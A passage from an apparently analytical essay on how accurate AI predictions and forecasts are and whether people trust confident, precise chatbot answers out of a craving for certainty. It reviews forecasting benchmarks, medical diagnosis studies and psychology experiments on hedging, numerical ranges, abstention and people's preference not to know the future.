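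R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. These scores make the models look more accurate than they are, because R² uses squared errors. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. With an R² of 0.05, it is under 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables that a sociologist would have picked did almost as well as the best machine learning.

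Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained life2vec, a model built like a language model, on the records of about six million people in Denmark. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as jobs, moves, incomes and diagnoses. It was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Newspapers reported an accuracy of 78%, but half of the people in that test had died. Suppose that outside the test 1% of such people die within four years, and that the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who don't. Of every 100 people it predicted would die, only three or four would. Its predictions could still help a researcher studying causes of early death, but it would be terrible to tell someone they will die soon because the model predicted it.

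Better algorithms can remove only some of the error. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to find out why the predictions had failed. Some of the error came from events after the last data collection, or from things no survey had asked about, such as a relative who stepped in to help. No algorithm could have extracted these from the data. Another part came from having too few families to learn complicated patterns from, and larger datasets like Denmark's can reduce it. An agency that scores families for welfare fraud or child neglect usually has fewer variables than the teams in the challenge had.

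### Forecasting public events

AI has made much more progress in forecasting public events, such as elections, prices and wars. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

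The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, scored 0.117 and the best model a year later scored 0.102 (lower scores are better). Superforecasters were then still 0.017 ahead, and the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

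Good Judgment, the superforecasters' employer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it is comparing improving machines with forecasts that don't change. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Using live questions also prevents a flaw common in earlier claims that AI had matched people. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that many researchers had tested models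 on events that were already over, so information about the results could leak into the test.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people and far better than most people, but an ordinary chatbot may not. Cassi's system, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

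For some questions, the market price is also an easier source of forecasts. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price, and in August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone had improved on it. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. When a market covers a question, people could do about as well by looking up the price.

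Matching superforecasters is still far from knowing the future. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every event an 89% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.1, close to the figures above, yet about one in nine of those events would not happen.

### Hard diagnoses and easy questions

Medicine offers an impressive recent comparison with experts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for doctors.

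An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reported 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that there were too few doctors and that they worked without textbooks, colleagues or other normal resources. The new study partly addresses this objection. Doctors scored 36% on the difficult cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system remained far ahead. However, Microsoft did not include teams of specialists, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would end up healthier. The company plans a hospital study in Boston.

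A doctor who ignored such a system on a baffling case would make a mistake, much as clinicians did when they ignored Meehl's formulas. She would also need to remember that the system gets about one case in six wrong.

Systems that do well on hard cases can still fail on easy ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

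Repeated chances of error would alone explain a good part of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. But errors also add up this way for anyone who uses a chatbot all day. Someone who asks 30 questions at 97% accuracy has a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

These errors are failures of robustness that matter to users, because rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The five best models solved every group of questions at least once in four attempts, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Users can therefore check an answer easily by asking again in different words and being suspicious if it changes. Smaller, faster models were much less consistent. The worst of the 12 that Kelly and colleagues highlight passed the consistency test on under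 19% of groups.

Models probably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions than on the exam, because each group in the exam started from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

Asking again doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time, and this seems to happen often with images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 visual items, and all eight failed 461 of the items (16%) on every attempt. A newer model, GPT-6-Astra, later came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested. A rival that was weaker overall still beat it at perceiving colour, so the model with the best average may not give the best answer to a particular question.

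### Does a chatbot know when it is wrong?

Users could cope with these errors if chatbots marked their doubtful answers. If ten of 100 answers were wrong and a user had time to check 20, checking at random would find about two errors. If six of the ten errors were among the 20 answers marked most doubtful, checking those would find six.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a chatbot states its confidence, the figure is just more text. On this account, training teaches a model how sure people tend to sound, but not how often people who sound that sure are right. The paper argues for a different kind of AI, trained directly on quantitative records, so stressing the weakness of language models helps its case.

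Its pessimism goes too far, though its description of how models learn may be right. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, two of the 15 models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. Inflated confidence figures can still rank answers usefully, as they did in the test by Khaitan and colleagues on open mathematical problems. Stated confidence is therefore a useful rough guide to what to check first.

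Users can't easily tell which models' expressed confidence to trust. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Developers can correct a system's stated confidence without retraining it. They might find that answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time on test questions, and adjust the display to match. Another method, conformal prediction, makes a system return a set of possible answers wide enough to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A doctor might see three candidate diagnoses instead of one. Both methods need test questions with known answers, and both can fail when users' questions differ from those. Even when they work, the 90% is an average, so a system could reach it by being right almost always about common illnesses and half the time about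 rare ones.

### Where strong reliance makes sense

How well a system performs matters a great deal, but so does the effort needed to find its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues mention the extreme case of OpenAI's AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof, so mathematicians can rely on the result without trusting the AI that helped find it.

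| Use | Is strong reliance reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Proofs that a computer checks, code with thorough tests | Yes, as far as the checks go |
| Heart-risk scores for deciding whom to offer a cheap tablet | Yes, for a policy covering many patients, with care near the threshold |
| Forecasts of public events from systems with a live record | Yes, as probabilities |
| Diagnosis of difficult cases | As a strong second opinion, until hospital trials report |
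| Everyday factual questions in text | Yes, if a mistake would be cheap |
| Reading details in images | Not without looking |
| How a particular child or family will fare | No |
| Whether to leave a job or a partner | No record exists to justify it |

People who follow this pattern are behaving reasonably, and much everyday reliance probably follows it. A craving for certainty adds little to the explanation of why these people rely on AI.

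But users can't tell from good average performance which answers are wrong. If a diagnostic system is right 83% of the time, a patient still can't see whether their diagnosis is among the other 17%, and correct and wrong answers may look the same on the screen.

The last two rows are also hard to explain by performance. Suppose someone quits her job on a chatbot's advice because it gave her fifty good answers about spreadsheets and tax forms. Those answers don't give it a track record in career advice. She may be overgeneralising, responding to how sure the answer sounds, or badly wanting the question settled. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these motives, because she would be just as likely to be wrong in all three cases.

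## Whether confident and precise answers win more belief than they deserve

A woman who leaves her job on a chatbot's advice may have believed it mainly because it sounded sure. "You should leave" seems more settled than "leaving might be better", and 14.04% looks more careful than "about 14%". The first of the three claims to test is that people read outputs as more certain than they are. This is true if such differences make people believe an output more when it is no more accurate. Psychologists began studying this question with human advisers years before ChatGPT.

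### Exact numbers

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people take an exact number as a sign of confidence. In their first experiment, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were exact, such as 2,611 miles, and others were round, such as 2,600 miles (both quoted in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*). The volunteers judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident.

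In the second experiment, 163 people played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. They guessed the prices of items with help from audience members, whose suggestions were either round ($60) or precise ($63), and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who gave precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could use false precision to seem like an expert.

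When people give estimates, though, it is sensible to trust the precise ones more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people had made under uncertainty, and found that people tended to be more confident in those with more significant figures, which also tended to be more accurate. The number of figures also gave information that people's stated confidence did not. Someone who says a train leaves at 9.42 instead of "about quarter to ten" has probably looked at a timetable rather than relied on memory.

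An algorithm can give an exact figure without exact knowledge behind it. A risk calculator shows two decimal places, even for a patient whose risk could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, because a programmer set the display that way. A reader who takes exactness as a sign of knowledge, which is reasonable with people, will therefore trust the figure too much. This mistake doesn't require a craving for certainty.

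Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain that an exact figure influences listeners more than a round one only when listeners assume that the speaker is cooperative and knows the subject. False precision should therefore mislead mostly people who already think the system is competent. The experiments used human speakers, so they can't show how large the effect is for a risk score. A direct test would show one group of patients a risk score of 14% and another a score of 14.04%, then ask both groups how far off the figure could be.

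### Sure advisers and certain advice

People don't seem to simply want certainty, because they often accept advice that admits doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants chose directly between advisers, most picked one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that they disliked hearing an adviser who seemed confident add "probably".

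People seem to distinguish between an adviser who doubts herself and one who says the outcome itself is uncertain. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain sounds as if she has done her work, while one who says "I'm not sure if it will rain" does not, though both may have looked at the same charts.

This counts against the strongest version of Nowotny's argument. People who craved certainty should prefer "it will rain" to "70%", and Gaertig and Simmons found no such preference. Their participants seem to have wanted a competent adviser more than a definite answer. (They also had little at stake, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis may feel differently.)

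Not everyone is impressed by confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on the test took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed highly predictable. Advisers could also appear more expert if their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. A chatbot that answers questions about tax forms and marriages in the same assured tone gives its users no such variation to judge by.

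### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot can give a fluent answer to almost any question, whereas a human adviser who doesn't know will often say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to such answers affects people's willingness to admit ignorance. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always decline to answer.

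The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent something. In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the model, while the others had no AI. From Study 1b onwards, those with AI could ask to see an answer, which was one of three that the model had produced earlier. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

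| Study | People | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
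| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all the questions. Study 2 also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without pay, average confidence was 30 for people with no AI and 76 for people with it. With pay, the averages were 38 and 74.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some who would have reached the right answer by themselves must have given a wrong one because the AI suggested it. This is unusual, since earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

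Paying participants helped a little. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and were right more often. The researchers had predicted that pay would make people answer "I don't know" more often, and that having AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies supported the second prediction. Where pay did increase "I don't know" answers, the increase was a few percentage points whether or not AI was available.

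The AI's advice cost people money. Under the payment rule, answering gained people money on average only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the paid half of Study 3, people without AI were right on 27% of questions and wrong on about 32%, so they lost roughly half a cent per question. People with AI were right on 16% and wrong on about 76%, so they lost six cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions. That loss is large compared with the task's basic fee of 30 pence.

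In Study 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. Answering is the right decision for someone who is 74% sure. These participants seem to have believed the answers, so indifference to a few cents probably isn't why the incentive failed.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because nobody had told the participants that the questions were chosen to defeat the model. People whose chatbots usually get films right have good reason to accept an answer about a football kit. When the researchers put the same six questions to three leading models, including GPT-5.5, all three got the Italian character's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. So the experiments show how people respond to wrong answers from a source they have reason to trust.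 As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't test whether an AI that is usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the answer's form. No participants saw the same wrong answers hedged or attributed to a stranger. The paper leaves open three explanations: people may have trusted the AI, felt that having any answer made it easier to commit to one, or been swayed by the fluent wording.

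An experiment by Li and colleagues, described in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), provides more direct evidence that an AI system's tone can affect how sure people feel. Participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that the AI expressed, and those who had worked with a highly confident system remained more confident after they stopped using it. Telling participants whether they were right reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

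### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it produces any text, but users normally don't see these probabilities. The researchers extracted them from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia. They showed 301 people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

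People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the model's internal probability was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the ordinary explanations had more confidence in the correct answer about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The internal probabilities were a useful indication of when the models were likely to be wrong, but the explanations left most of that information out.

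Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%. Participants who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time might not have been far wrong about ordinary use. The choice of questions doesn't explain as easily why participants had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, because expecting too much of every answer equally wouldn't change how they ranked them.

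In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest replies had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Yet the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to mean much.

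Length is therefore the clearest case in which form raises belief without a matching gain in accuracy. As with exact numbers, the habit of trusting longer answers is easy to understand, because a person who can talk for two minutes about colliding carts has probably studied some physics. But a language model can easily write as many words in support of a wrong answer as a right one.

People also rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than those that began "I am sure", with "somewhat sure" in between. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

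| How the answer begins | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The small differences may therefore be noise, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. People evidently pay close attention to expressions of doubt, so it is surprising that "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, persuaded two-thirds of the readers and did as well as "I'm fairly sure it's". Many people apparently assume that an answer is reliable if it contains no sign of doubt.

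### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

If confident wording produces too much belief, developers could try making chatbots hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot and were wrong half the time. One of these three groups saw only answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the last, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

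| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Gave the correct answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | Not asked |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

People in the group without AI never saw its answers, so their 58% is how often they happened to reach the same conclusion as the AI. Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people less confident in the AI, less likely to agree with it and more likely to answer correctly. General hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

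The gain came on questions the AI answered wrong. On those questions, people who saw plain answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people with no AI. Hedges narrowed this gap, but people without AI were still the most accurate. One reason is that 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of people who saw plain answers. They also finished sooner. This doesn't mean that people are better off without AI search in general, because this system was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

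First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return therefore has a reason to remove the phrases that made users more accurate. General hedges did not reduce people's willingness to use the system, but they also improved accuracy less. This pattern is consistent with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that human advisers lost standing when they were unsure of themselves, but not when they described uncertainty in the world.

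When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, most thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, but a few suggested that its makers wanted to avoid liability or make it seem more human. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer more carefully. Chatbots that attach the same warning to every medical reply probably encourage people to see hedges this way.

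### Ranges around a number

Readers can see from a numerical range how uncertain a figure is, but with a verbal hedge they have to guess. Officials often worry that giving a range will damage trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment. People who saw numerical uncertainty recognised that the figure was less certain and were slightly less confident in it, but their trust in the source hardly changed. Uncertainty expressed only in words reduced trust somewhat more, though the effects were small.

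Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found much the same during the pandemic, when people were frightened and the figures kept changing. In their international experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

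This is close to the ideal response. A person who learns that an estimate of 24% could be anything from 8% to 58% should trust the estimate less without thinking less of the doctor for admitting it. The results also weaken one excuse for false precision, that the public would lose faith in experts who showed their margins of error. However, the results concern published facts and statistics, and people may react more strongly to a forecast about their own health.

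Ranges can also make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of their studies, people were at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, and often more likely. So a range can make people believe the exact figure less yet be more willing to act on the advice.

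This is a good result if the range reflects the real uncertainty. A person with a vague hunch should usually prefer a forecast from someone who knows how wrong it might be. But it also means that adding a range doesn't reliably make people more cautious. A company could put a narrow, unjustified interval around a bad prediction and make it more convincing than the number alone.

### When the AI gives no advice

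An AI system can also give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. They recruited 600 people and analysed responses from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

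One group always received advice from the AI. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and they saw the message "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| | Switched when the AI had always advised | Switched when it had sometimes abstained |
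|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially expert (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

Abstention made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to accept advice. Willingness fell slightly among the others, but that drop could have been due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how often their first choices were good.

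Abstention did not noticeably raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, but it seems to have kept them from tiring of the AI. Before the first abstention, experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates on questions they had first got wrong. Afterwards, the rate fell from 57% to 41% for experts who always received advice and stayed high for those whose AI sometimes abstained. The second group also reported less mental effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6.

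Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that abstention works by relieving this effort. But they estimate that the relief accounts for only about two percentage points of increased acceptance, while the whole increase among experts was about 15. The rest may reflect irritation with the AI that always gave advice, which replaced the two abstentions with recommendations of another good option, even to people who had already chosen well. However, the researchers looked for signs that disagreement had put the experts off and found none.

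The experiment leaves out the main reason for building a system that abstains, which is to withhold its worst answers so that the remaining advice is more accurate. The researchers chose the abstentions at random, and the advice was always sound, so participants could not learn anything about a question's difficulty from a missing answer. If a real system did withhold its worst answers, the experts' greater willingness to accept advice would be an advantage. If it withheld answers for other reasons, such as legal risk, people might accept bad advice more readily because they believed someone had filtered it.

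### When stating uncertainty helps

The same change in an output can affect what people believe, what they do and how much they like the system in different ways.

| Change | Belief | Decisions | Satisfaction and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Less confidence in the AI's answers | Less agreement, more correct answers | Less wish to use the system |
| Numerical range on a statistic (van der Bles and colleagues) | Slightly less confidence in the figure | Not the subject of the study | Trust in the source almost unchanged |
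| Range on a forecast (Gaertig and Simmons) | Not the main measure | Advice followed as often or more | Advisers who give ranges rated no worse |
| Abstention, self-rated experts (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Confidence in the advice about the same | Advice accepted more often | Less mental effort |

A researcher who measured only trust could therefore conclude that first-person hedges are harmful, even though the hedges made people more accurate. Ranges might seem to make people more cautious if a study measured only belief, although people may follow advice more often when it includes a range.

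Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording of an answer matched the model's internal probability, so that people saw "I am not sure" only when the model was unsure. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where people also gave their own answers, they didn't get more questions right.

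The likely reason is that they had no better source of answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Kim's participants could look up a medical question elsewhere, and first-person hedges led them to do so more often. Learning that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if people can check the answer, ask someone else or delay the decision.

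The effect of hedging also depends on which answers are hedged. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%, because some people rejected good advice.

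If these figures held elsewhere, a first-person hedge would improve users' accuracy on average only for answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, since 3 / (3 + 8.4) is 0.26. For general hedges, which lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, the threshold would be about 43%. Kim's system was wrong half the time, so even random hedges helped. If a system were right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower users' accuracy by about two points on the hedged answers. The figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but any hedge that makes people reject some good advice will have a threshold of this kind. A good chatbot should therefore save "I'm not sure" for the minority of answers that are really doubtful, which requires it to estimate fairly accurately when it is likely to be wrong.

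The threshold for hedging, like the value of checking, also depends on the stakes. If the question is whether two medicines are safe together, a hedge might be worthwhile even at a 3% chance of error. The user also needs to know what kind of doubt the hedge expresses. "There is a 3% chance that this is wrong, so ask a pharmacist" gives her a reason to act, while "I'm not sure" could express many kinds of doubt.

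These conditions are easiest to meet for risk scores and factual questions, because developers can compare stated confidence with what turned out to be true. They are much harder to meet for advice about someone's life. A developer could train a chatbot to put "I'm not sure, but" before "you should leave the job", and the studies suggest that many users would take the advice less seriously. But without a record of how such advice turns out, nobody could tell whether the hedge was warranted, or whether advice given without one was any better.

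## Whether the wish to remove uncertainty is the motive

People can believe a confident chatbot without craving certainty. To support Nowotny's claim about the motive, researchers would have to find that people who crave certainty more also rely more on forecasts.

Suppose a man waiting for a scan result asks a chatbot what his symptoms probably mean. If he wants certainty, we would expect him to rely on the answer most when he feels most unsure, and more than a calmer friend with the same symptoms would. He should even welcome bad news, because it ends the waiting. If he judges the chatbot by its performance, his reliance should depend on its record and the effort of checking its answers, not on his mood. If he wants protection from blame, he should rely on it mainly when somebody may ask him to justify himself.

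| Motive | Reliance should rise with | People should welcome a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Felt uncertainty and need for closure | Even if they can do nothing about it |
| Performance | Accuracy and effort saved | If they can use it |
| Protection from blame | Having to answer to others | If it would defend their decision |

Need for closure is a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. Psychologists measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" describe them.

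### Waiting for a shock

Uncertainty can be unpleasant. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues showed 45 people one of two rocks on each of 320 trials and asked them to guess whether a snake was underneath. Every snake came with a painful electric shock to the hand, whatever the person had guessed. The odds changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep relearning them. The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was at any moment.

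Participants reported the most stress when they thought a shock was 50% likely. The researchers measured uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a shock, which gives 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. Someone who was almost sure a shock was coming therefore tended to be calmer than someone who thought the odds were even. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, also found high anxiety when a cue meant a 50% chance of a shock.

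This is good evidence for Nowotny's idea that people feel relieved to know even when the news is bad. Participants could do nothing to prevent the shocks, so knowing had little practical use beyond letting them brace. But nobody offered them a forecast, and the experiment can't show that they would have sought one or believed it too readily. Stress may even have made them more careful, since people whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely tended to guess better, with a correlation of 0.37 for reported stress and 0.62 for pupil size.

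The formula also implies that a risk score can increase uncertainty for the people it flags. Suppose again that 2% of 10,000 people will develop an illness, and that a person the algorithm flags has a 14% chance of it. Before the screening, everyone's uncertainty is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. For a flagged person it rises to 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.12, which is six times as much. It falls for everyone else, but the average over all 10,000 people drops by only about a tenth.

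A person who is flagged and understands the score should feel less certain than before. The score can remove uncertainty for people who get a reassuring result or who mistake a 14% probability for a certainty. Someone who hates uncertainty and understands probability might sensibly refuse the test.

### People who would rather not know

When surveyed, many people say they would rather not know the future. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked 1,016 adults in Germany, in face-to-face interviews at home, whether they would want to know about future misfortunes.

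| Would you want to know today… | No | Uncertain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| whether your marriage will end in divorce (if newly married)? | 86.5% | Not reported | 13.5% |

A second survey, of 1,002 people in Spain, confirmed the general pattern. The researchers also asked about pleasant or neutral matters, such as the sex of an unborn child and the result of a recorded football match. Between 40% and 70% of participants preferred not to know, and only 1% consistently wanted to know.

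The questions offered free and complete certainty about things that matter a great deal to most people. If people valued certainty for its own sake, far more should have accepted.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals by anticipated regret. People imagine the possible answers, compare each one with staying ignorant, and avoid the choice they could regret most. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old woman values learning that she will die early at −50, learning that she will live an average span at 0, and learning that she will live long at +20. She could regret finding out by as much as 50 points, but she could regret staying ignorant by at most 20, the value of the good news she would miss, so she chooses ignorance without needing to estimate how likely each answer is.

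This theory predicts that risk-averse people, who would take a sure sum of money over a gamble that pays more on average, are more likely to prefer not knowing the future. If a general craving for certainty explained people's choices, risk-averse people should instead be especially keen to know it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero found, as they had predicted, that people who preferred ignorance were more averse to risk and bought life and legal insurance more often. A liking for safe choices and a wish to know what will happen therefore seem to be separate.

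People might not act as they say they would in a survey. A study described in Scientific American partly tested this. People who said in a survey that they tended to avoid information were also more likely, two weeks later, to avoid websites with possibly painful facts, such as their own risk of burnout.

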